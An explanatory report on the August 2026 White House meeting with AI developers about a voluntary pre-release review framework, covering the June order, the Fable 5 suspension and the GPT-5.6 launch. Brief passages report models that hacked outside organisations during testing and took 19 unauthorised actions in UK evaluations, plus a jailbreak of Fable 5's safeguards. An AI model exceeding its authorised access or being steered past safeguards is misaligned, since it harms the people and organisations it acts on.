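# The August 4, 2026 White House meeting with AI companies on reviewing models before release

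## Why did the White House call AI companies in on August 4, 2026?

On August 4, 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies met White House officials in Washington to discuss how the government would review advanced AI models before their release. Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the White House, hosted the meeting. They discussed an unpublished framework that sets out how developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their models. The meeting was closed to the press, and the White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what outsiders know about the meeting comes from unnamed people who spoke to a few news organisations.

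President Trump ordered the framework on June 2 and gave federal agencies 60 days to produce it, so the meeting came three days after the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that a White House official announced on Monday, August 3, that the agencies had met the deadline. A source told Axios that a staff-level meeting with companies would follow on Tuesday. "Staff-level" means policy and technical employees, not chief executives.

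The companies had their own reason to want the meeting. In June the government had intervened in the release of two companies' newest models, both times without a published procedure. That left every developer with a strong model on the way unsure how the government would treat it.

### The model that alarmed Washington

The events that led to the meeting began on April 7, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because of its skill at finding software flaws. Most programs contain mistakes, a few of which let an attacker in, and finding those used to take rare expertise. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD,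 an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

That skill is useful both to defenders patching software flaws and to attackers exploiting them. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to a group of large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations that look after critical software. Officials in Washington worried about who else would soon have a similar model. Foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use the flaws such models find, as DW explained. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

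Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Mythos sped up policy work already under way, led by White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. The Commerce Department was also testing models before release, through a voluntary programme at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic were early members, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had since agreed to take part. Officials feared Mythos but also wanted to use it, and had pressed for more federal agencies to get access so that they could look for security weaknesses in their own networks.

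Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 in front of technology executives but called the event off, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Bond and Shivaram, 2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, a period later cut to 30 days. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had objected to the 90 days in person. He called the 30-day version "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their launches.

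### What Trump ordered on June 2

Much of the June 2 order deals with the government's own computers and a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can share information about software flaws they find. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), led to the August 4 meeting. It gives two jobs to three departments: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service; and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. All three must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

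One job was to build a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others. Commerce, which had been doing the testing, takes part but does not make the final decision.

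Only cyber skill counts towards making a model a "covered frontier model", so one that was alarmingly good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the term. The order also sets no numerical threshold, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, that a company could use to work out whether its model qualifies. The think tank IAPS listed this among the consequential questions the order left unanswered. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who otherwise welcomed the order, told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". Londoño worried that the government could use that discretion against a company it was fighting with. Anthropic, then in a bitter contract dispute with the Pentagon, was the obvious example.

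The other job was to design the framework, and to do so "with AI developers". It has to let a developer do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that receive the model before the general public does.

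The order's review window covers the 30 days before the developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners", wording that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* keeps. Bond and Shivaram describe it as the 30 days before public release, and O'Brien does much the same. The difference matters because a covered model can go first to the government and then to trusted partners before it reaches the public, and the order sets a time limit only for the government's stage. A company could hand over a model, wait 30 days, and still face weeks of restricted release. Sacks's optimistic reading works only if the partner stage is short or if the company would have wanted one anyway.

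It is also unclear what officials would do with the time. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made this point to Bloomberg. When a researcher privately reports a software flaw, the vendor can fix it before it becomes public, but early access to a whole model gives no one a specific flaw to fix. The order's best answer is probably the third item on the list, under which the government could help give banks, hospitals and utilities access to the model so that they can find their own security flaws before attackers get the same tool.

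Section 3 of the order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the "benchmarking process". That process produces the threshold, which Axios reads as classified too. This seems right, because the threshold would be of little use to anyone who cannot see the benchmarks. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Nothing in the order classifies the framework, and this omission is central to the later dispute over keeping the framework from the public.

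The administration has quoted Section 3(c) more often than any other clause. It provides that nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The White House added on social media that day that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But Section 3(c) applies only to Section 3. It prevents the framework from serving as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not take away any power that an agency already holds under another law. The Commerce Department used such a power within ten days.

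### Two interventions in June

On June 9, Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards, went on general sale. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off access for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

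The letter did not give details of the security concern. Most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic, which was not a neutral party. By its account, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic tested the same tasks on older and weaker models, found that they could do them too, and concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. It still trained a new filter against the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the time making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Other companies can learn little from his statement about the standard they have to meet.

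The jailbreak should have worried other developers less than the fact that Anthropic had already cooperated with the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government took part in testing the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This was roughly the kind of early access that the framework is meant to arrange, yet Anthropic still lost its best product overnight, three days after release.

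Two weeks later, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which would host the August meeting, and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This time there was no legal order. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies.

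It is unclear who chose those companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean anything from asking for permission to sending a list. Accounts of how the restrictions ended also conflict. When OpenAI announced in early July that the model would go on general release on July 9, a source said the administration had given a green light after further tests by CAISI. A White House official denied this in a statement that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added to its story, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was formally right, given Section 3(c). But Lutnick had reportedly wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had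 tested *and approved* the model, and a company that had just watched Fable 5 disappear had good reason to doubt that the government's requests were optional.

By the end of June, both companies were asking for a settled procedure. OpenAI wrote that limited previews at the government's request should not become the "long-term default" and that it wanted "a repeatable process". Anthropic went further. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with transparent rules that apply equally to every leading developer. A voluntary framework could give OpenAI most of what it asked for, but only Congress could pass the statute Anthropic wanted.

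### What was still open in August

Pressure grew in July, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI's disclosure involved one organisation and Anthropic's involved three, as Chan reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. The three best-known American developers had now each dealt with officials over particular models, with no common rules in force.

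Shortly before the August 4 meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats sent the administration a letter citing both June episodes. They asked what standard officials use to judge whether a model is a security risk, what law lets them act, which agencies decide, and what a company can do if it disagrees. The senators also argued that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, partly agreed, as Gioino reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). Bresnick thinks unpredictability makes things worse, but that companies choose Chinese models mostly because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

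They are easy to adapt because many of them are open-weight (also called "open" or "open-source" in news reports), which means anyone can download the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, and run or modify the model on their own machines. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are closed models, available only through their developers' services or chosen partners. The June 2 order doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off in an evening, but a developer can't turn off an open-weight model once strangers have copied it, so any check on it has to come before release. Meta and Nvidia, which both sent people to the August 4 meeting, have released open-weight models.

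Reports differ on whether the framework was finished by then. The White House official told Axios that it was complete. An official told CBS News the same in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, adding that Tuesday's meeting was for discussing it with industry. But Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote on the evening of the meeting that the companies had gone over "the current draft" and that it was unclear whether the text was final. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft in July. Whether or not the text was final, the administration needed the companies because the framework was voluntary and would have no effect unless developers agreed to use it.

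According to Axios, the companies wanted to know early whether the models they were already building were likely to count as covered. A developer that finds out late may have to fit up to 30 days of government access, and then a partner stage of unknown length, into a launch it has already scheduled.

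## How much of the framework had the companies seen before the meeting?

Hours before the meeting, Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework". But a day earlier, Axios had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the August 1 deadline. According to Gioino, Politico had reported much the same, adding that the three companies sent in edits in late July.

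Both accounts can be true if the three companies saw a draft in July but had not seen the finished text. This is the most likely reading, but it is an inference, because none of these outlets explained how its report fits with the others. No outlet has reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft or any of the smaller companies saw a draft.

### May: a briefing and a leaked order

The Office of the National Cyber Director had briefed companies on the plan once before, on Tuesday, May 19, when Trump was expected to sign the order within days. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Reflection AI were there, along with cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks. Officials described a voluntary arrangement under which developers would share their models with the government up to 90 days before public release. (The wording hardened as the story spread. Srivastava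 (2026), in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, a Reuters summary, wrote that developers "would be required to notify" the government of major releases.)

Selected industry representatives also had the text of the draft order by that Tuesday evening at the latest, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site. Politico then obtained and published the seven-page document. Its section on the framework closely matches the one in the June 2 order, except that its review window is longer.

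By late May, anyone could read the outline of the framework. Like the signed order, the draft set no threshold for which models were covered. It also did not specify who would run the tests day to day or what would happen if officials disliked the results.

Industry used its early look at the order to push back. PPC Land, drawing on Politico and Axios, lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks among the opponents and OpenAI among the supporters. Some critics worried that a 90-day window would delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Times of Oman's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review*, relaying CNN, reports that some companies wanted a window of about 14 days.

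Besides the lead over China, Trump gave reporters a vaguer reason for calling off the signing: "I didn't like certain aspects of it." A pettier reason may have been that the top chief executives could not attend and planned to send more junior people, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Here's the executive order on AI that gave Trump cold feet*. Whatever the main reason, the signed order included the shorter window the critics wanted, so a company that saw a draft early had a real chance of changing it. The cyber office may have shown its next draft to so few firms because of what happened in May, although no official has said so.

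### July: talks, then a draft

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. Stan (2026) relays in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad. Access abroad had been contentious since the Fable 5 episode. The Financial Times said an announcement might come within a week, but the talks continued for the rest of the month.

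Meanwhile, OpenAI was learning how a review worked by going through one. When GPT-5.6 was about to go on general release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that he expected the next model to go "much smoother" because the company now understood the process. According to Semafor, people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. If it did, OpenAI knew a good deal about the framework from experience, whether or not it had read any documents about it.

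The Information published the fullest account of the draft, which 杨 relays in Chinese in *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Three people familiar with the matter said that the Office of the National Cyber Director had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about two weeks earlier, and that the companies had returned joint edits. The report appeared in late July, so the draft must have gone out around the middle of the month. Politico's date of "late July" fits this timeline if it refers to the edits. The Information could not find out how the review would work.

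Only one of the companies' requests has become public. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. AI companies do this constantly, and they were presumably worried that officials might treat each experimental version as a release that needed its own review. Campus Technology doesn't report when the White House agreed. If it was before August 4, the three companies already knew at least one thing about the finished framework when they arrived.

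杨 also describes a second plan in circulation, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to shape. It proposed an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Industry would pay for the regulator, which would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because this plan was separate from the draft framework and more ambitious, news that companies were talking to Bessent in July is weak evidence that they were reading the framework.

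### The last week before the meeting

Two chief executives visited Washington in the week before the meeting. Jensen Huang of Nvidia came on Tuesday, July 28. He wanted to calm officials' and lawmakers' fears about open-weight models and Chinese competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). The Chinese startup Moonshot AI had recently released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model that alarmed some in Washington.

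Huang met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Senators Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, according to Longport's *A Major Push! From Silicon Valley to Washington*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also reports a meeting with Trump. Huang may well have influenced officials' views on open-weight models, but neither article reports that he read the framework or commented on its text.

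Altman's visit had more to do with the framework. He was due to meet officials on July 29 and 30 to brief them on OpenAI's next model. *OpenAI, Trump Administration Discuss Voluntary AI Safety Testing* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that he met Bessent and Lutnick while the government was seeking industry's views on the testing process. Asked whether and when OpenAI would release the model, Altman told reporters, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about," according to *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (PYMNTS), which cites Politico.

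박 (2026) went further in *출시 전 30일간 검증"…백악관, AI기업과 '해킹 방지' 방안 비공개 논의*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, writing that Altman had visited the White House, presented the model, known as Astra, and discussed details of the tests. The article gives no source for this. If it is right, OpenAI's chief executive had discussed some of the specifics less than a week before Semafor reported that the company had yet to see them. Both reports could be true, since Altman could have discussed the tests without being given the document. Still, the iNews24 report is a reason to think OpenAI's staff had some idea of what they would hear on August 4.

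The invitation contained little detail for companies. The Information reported, citing five people, that the administration had invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to review "the completed version" of the framework. A different person said the invitation listed next steps for the framework and an unspecified related event as the subjects of the meeting. Semafor's sources had also noticed the event but did not know what it was.

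The companies probably had not seen the framework before the day of the meeting. Neither The Information nor Semafor reported that a copy came with the invitation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told the companies they would hold a public event about the framework later in August. The invitation's mention of "next steps" probably referred to that event. A White House official also used that phrase with Axios on August 3, which suggests that the administration thought the drafting was over and wanted to discuss putting the framework to use.

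### Can both accounts be right?

Semafor's own reporting is the best evidence that both accounts can be true. A week before the meeting, its *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reported that OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google to give feedback on a draft. Semafor did not correct or withdraw that story, so its August 4 item was probably not meant to contradict it. The August 4 item also refers to the framework as completed on schedule, so "details of the framework" most naturally means details of the completed version.

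On July 30, Reuters reported that the administration still hoped to complete the framework in the coming days. If that was accurate, the finished text was less than a week old when the companies met, and anyone outside government had very little time to see it beforehand.

The evidence for the July draft is fairly strong. The Information, Semafor, Axios and Politico each reported that the three companies had commented on or edited a draft. Some of the four may have shared sources, and Axios gave no source for its claim, but it would be odd for all of them to be wrong, especially as none of the three companies is known to have denied it. Many other articles repeated the story, including *White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026) on the law-firm blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, but they add no further evidence.

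The claim that nobody outside government had seen the finished text has less support. Semafor named four firms, introduced them with the word "including", and did not say how many people it had spoken to or where they worked. Nobody has reported that a company saw the final version early, but the process was closed and there were only a handful of anonymous sources, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that none did.

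Newsquawk's *The White House has a framework for how to review advanced AI* relays an August 3 Politico story in which four people familiar with the planning expected companies to "review a draft" at the meeting, so the text may not have been final even then. The accounts can still be reconciled if officials brought a later version to the meeting than the one they sent out in mid-July, whether or not that later version was final.

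The conflict would also disappear if "details" meant the tests and the threshold for a covered model, which the administration treats as classified. The cyber office is unlikely to have included those in an ordinary draft sent to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the three companies could have edited everything they received without learning whether their next models would be covered. This reading and the first may both be true.

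Officials probably presented little on August 4 that was new to the three companies, but this is harder to judge because the White House has published neither version. The edits were made in late July and the administration declared the framework complete by August 1, which left little time for a rewrite. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that one instruction companies reportedly received, about how close to launch a model should be when they submit it, was "roughly where things stood in July".

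No outlet listed Meta among the companies that commented in July. Semafor included it among those still waiting for details, and Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed the May draft order. The White House official did tell Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" industry partners than the three, but that could mean anything from sharing text to sending an invitation. Based on the available reporting, Meta's staff came to the meeting knowing only the public order, the leaked May draft and whatever they had heard from others in the industry.

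## Who was invited, who attended and who was left out?

Only Meta confirmed on the record that the White House had invited it. A company spokesperson told Reuters this on August 3, according to Rozen's *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). The other names come from unnamed people or from articles that give no source. An administration official confirmed the meeting in advance but did not say who would attend, according to the wire story *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google declined to comment, according to another wire story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

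### The six large companies

Before the meeting, The Information named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Rozen added Meta. On Tuesday morning, Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026) cited four sources who expected staff from all four companies to attend.

Reports that evening named two more companies. Forlini listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, plus "a variety of smaller companies", and noted that Fortune was first to report Microsoft's presence. Axios' sources also said that Nvidia staff took part. The next day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), a story in the conservative news site the Daily Signal, named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On August 6, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gave Fortune's second list, which included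 Google but not Microsoft.

| Company | Named before the meeting (invited or expected) | Named after the meeting (attended) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Information: five people. Reuters: four sources | Forlini: sources familiar with the matter. Nolan, Mitchell: no source given for the list |
| Anthropic | The Information: five people. Rozen: one person. Reuters: four sources | Forlini: sources familiar with the matter. Nolan, Mitchell: no source given for the list |
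| Google | The Information: five people. Reuters: four sources | Nolan, Mitchell: no source given for the list. Gioino: "reportedly". Not on Forlini's list |
| Meta | Rozen: company spokesperson, on the record. Reuters: four sources | Forlini: sources familiar with the matter. Nolan: no source given for the list |
| Nvidia | Not named | Forlini, Axios: sources familiar with the matter or the discussions. Nolan: no source given for the list |
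| Microsoft | Not named | Forlini: sources familiar with the matter |

Google almost certainly attended, although Forlini didn't list it. Forlini wrote that attendees "included" the companies named, so the list was not meant to be complete. Google had also helped edit the draft in July, and it would have been odd for the company to skip the briefing on the result. Its invitation is well sourced, but its attendance is inferred from that invitation, because the articles that place Google at the meeting don't attribute the claim to anyone who would know.

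No advance report listed Microsoft as invited, and the only directly sourced account of its attendance is Forlini's report. AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) named all six companies but credited US media for the list. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also named all six but gave no source, so neither article adds much to Forlini's report. Microsoft's presence would not be surprising, since it had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test its models.

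xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had too, but none of the August 4 lists mentions it. In September, xAI signed a set of safety commitments after a roundtable with Trump, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Those signatories match the August list, except that xAI replaces Microsoft. xAI may have missed the August meeting or may have been one of the companies that nobody named.

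### The smaller companies

None of these outlets named the smaller companies. They may have been the kinds of companies on the guest list for the May briefing, which included the startup Reflection AI, cybersecurity firms and banks. Forlini wrote "smaller companies" rather than smaller AI labs, so they could include security firms as well as model developers.

Government records may not settle who attended, either. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary on a little-known site that tracks AI disputes, the government responded on October 30 by listing 30 records and withholding all of them in full. Of these, 28 are messages to AI labs about which partners could have early access to a covered model,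 so they would presumably show which labs were dealing with the government. But Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of document, which do not include a list of August 4 attendees, so it could win the case and still not learn who was there.

### How many companies, and how many meetings?

Semafor put the size of the meeting at "a handful of tech firms", while 高 put it at more than ten companies. 高 gives no source for that number and may have estimated it from Forlini's list of six large companies and a "variety" of smaller ones, which would probably come to more than ten.

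Nolan reported, citing one source, that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room "when the framework ...". This may not conflict with the longer lists, because Nolan used the remark to illustrate a worry that a few dominant firms are shaping AI rules, and eight or ten companies are a handful compared with the whole industry. In the same article, Nolan named five companies and mentioned "other leading AI companies" without treating this as a contradiction.

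But "when the framework was discussed" is an odd detail to add if everyone was there the whole time. It suggests that some companies came for another part of the day. Axios' wording is consistent with this. On August 3, it expected "a staff-level meeting", but afterward it wrote of "staff-level meetings" in one story and "meetings held at the White House" in another. Officials could have gone through the text with a small group and briefed other companies more generally. That would also explain how Forlini's sources could list smaller companies while Nolan's source remembered only a few.

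There is little evidence that the White House held more than one session. Semafor, Politico and Fortune all wrote of one meeting, while Axios wrote of more than one but never explained why. No outlet has reported a schedule or said which companies were in which session. The possibility matters mainly because a company, especially a smaller one, could have "attended" without seeing the framework.

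### Who represented the companies?

The companies sent staff, according to The Information ("staffers"), Axios ("staff-level") and Reuters ("staff"), each citing its own sources. A Politico story published the next morning, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), also referred to "staffers from top tech companies".

Several other outlets described the companies' participants as more senior than The Information did, which called them "staffers". The wire story that quoted the administration official referred to "AI executives", and AFP to "tech leaders". SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) cited The Information but wrote "senior representatives". The site's report on the meeting itself, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), uses "representatives"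 in its first paragraph and "executives" in its second.

Mitchell's story is the best evidence for "executives", because it drew on people familiar with the meeting. But it doesn't attribute that word to them, and it misdates the June 2 order by a day, so its wording may not be exact. "Executive" and "staff" could also describe the same person. Most companies would consider a vice president for policy an executive, but the White House might call that person "staff" because it had been talking to Sam Altman the week before.

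No outlet has named anyone who represented a company on August 4, and none reported that a chief executive attended. The photographs published with two of the stories could mislead readers about this, because they were taken in June. The Information used one of Altman, Trump and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, at a summit. Gioino's article used one of Altman with Trump, under a headline that began "Trump meets AI giants", but its text says only that "the White House" met the companies. No report says that Trump attended. Chief executives attended the September roundtable that Duball described.

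### Who hosted it?

The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted the meeting, according to one person who also described the invitation to The Information. 高 named the same office after the event. This is consistent with the office having run the May briefing and sent out the July draft.

Nobody has reported which officials were there. Reuters mentioned only Trump's "advisers". Sean Cairncross, who leads the office, is the obvious candidate, but he was in Las Vegas at some point that week, when the city was hosting the Black Hat security conference. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, includes remarks he made there about open-source AI but doesn't give the day. Cairncross may have hosted the companies on Tuesday and then flown out, or he may have left the meeting to his deputies, which would have been normal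 if the companies were sending staff.

高 also reported that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge of dealing with companies on AI regulation. Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together. 高 does not say that any of the three attended the meeting.

### Who was left out?

Axios reported after the meeting that companies without an invitation "remain in the dark" about the framework's contents. Researchers, policymakers and allied governments outside the process did not know the contents either. No public record shows anyone asking to attend and being refused, so "left out" here means only that no report says they attended.

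A month later, Gold (2026) wrote in Semafor, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that the White House had previewed the framework with "a select group of tech companies". Gold added that only a few people had seen it and the administration had generally excluded "smaller and open-source AI companies" from its conversations.

Nvidia and Meta, which both develop open-weight models, attended the meeting. 高 reports that they and Microsoft had already argued through an open-weight alliance against restricting models too early. By that account, half of the six large companies at the meeting were advocates of open models. Other open-weight developers were probably left out because of their size. Nvidia could argue for open models in general, but it also sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry and doesn't have the same worries as a startup whose only product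 is a model.

Gold's account is hard to reconcile with the White House official's claim that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Forlini's list is right, at least three more large companies and some smaller ones came to the meeting, so the official was right that there were more than three. Gold gives no source for the claim about exclusions, but that claim is stronger for coming after a month in which the White House could have briefed more companies.

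Axios' sources said that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Officials had little reason to brief companies on a review that would not apply to them, which may innocently explain a short guest list. But a company that wasn't invited can't easily tell whether the review will apply to it, because its next model may be much stronger than its last. Even before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Smaller labs also complain that the arrangement favours their large competitors.

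Congress had no reported role in the meeting. In their letter, Senator Gillibrand and four colleagues asked basic questions that show how little they had been told. They called the whole arrangement a "black-box U.S. Government process", Gioino reported. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right were still urging the White House to involve Congress, according to Gold.

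Allied governments have a practical interest in the framework because their banks and hospitals run on much of the same software. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Britain was already testing some of the models that prompted the White House to act. Nolan reported that its AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In those tests, the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

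## What did officials tell the companies about how closed models would be reviewed?

Officials told the companies that the government would review closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that developers should submit them shortly before release. Officials from several parts of the administration would examine each model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Most of this comes from one Axios article, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which cited "multiple sources briefed on meetings held at the White House". Those sources could include both people who attended and people who heard about the meetings from a colleague.

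Nolan also had a source, but attributed little of the framework's content to that person except that its key terms had no clear definition. Nolan relied on earlier reports for much of the rest, so where Fortune and Axios agree on a detail, both may be relying on the same account.

Bot Mutiny reports that the government's October list of withheld records includes the framework, a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal to hand over key documents. Seven pages would leave little room for detailed rules, so details missing from sources' descriptions may also be missing from the framework.

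### Which models count?

According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Dahlkamp and colleagues independently reported a similar scope. Three people familiar with the policy told them it would focus on top-tier products from American developers and exempt open models.

Under the June 2 order's definition, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a threshold based on secret tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". The reported definition differs from the order's by excluding open models and in at least one other way.

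Axios' sources probably used "national security risks" as a loose phrase for "cyber capabilities". Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the framework as a way of vetting cybersecurity risks, and the only tests the order calls for are cyber tests. If the framework does use the broader phrase and officials apply it literally, they could review models that the order leaves out, such as one that is dangerous only in biology.

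The term "state-of-the-art" could make a bigger difference to which models are reviewed. If the NSA set its threshold at the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington in April, every later closed model with that much skill would be covered, even after a dozen companies had one. Under a state-of-the-art test, the same model would stop counting once better ones came out. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, raises the same problem with the word "frontier", which it calls "a moving relative benchmark". The choice of test could decide whether the government ever reviews models from a developer that is always six months behind the leaders.

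Both Axios and Nolan's source said that neither term had a clear definition. Officials may not have settled on one, or the real definition may be the classified threshold, which the framework could describe only vaguely. The second explanation seems more likely, because the order had already assigned the NSA to set that threshold.

A company in touch with officials can ask them to clarify what is vague, and the order requires the framework to allow such questions. But the company can't check the answer or use it to predict how officials will treat its next model. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said on LinkedIn that a voluntary framework for closed models only "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, AFP reported.

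### When should a company submit a model?

People familiar with the talks told Axios that officials encouraged companies to wait until a model was nearly ready to launch before sharing it. Nolan puts it a little more strongly, writing that officials reportedly "told" companies to do this and not to send early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. "Encouraged" is probably more accurate, since the arrangement is voluntary.

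The order has no such instruction. It lets developers ask whether "model(s) under development" are covered, and separately lets them give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. The reported advice is consistent with the order if companies ask early whether a model is covered and submit it for review late.

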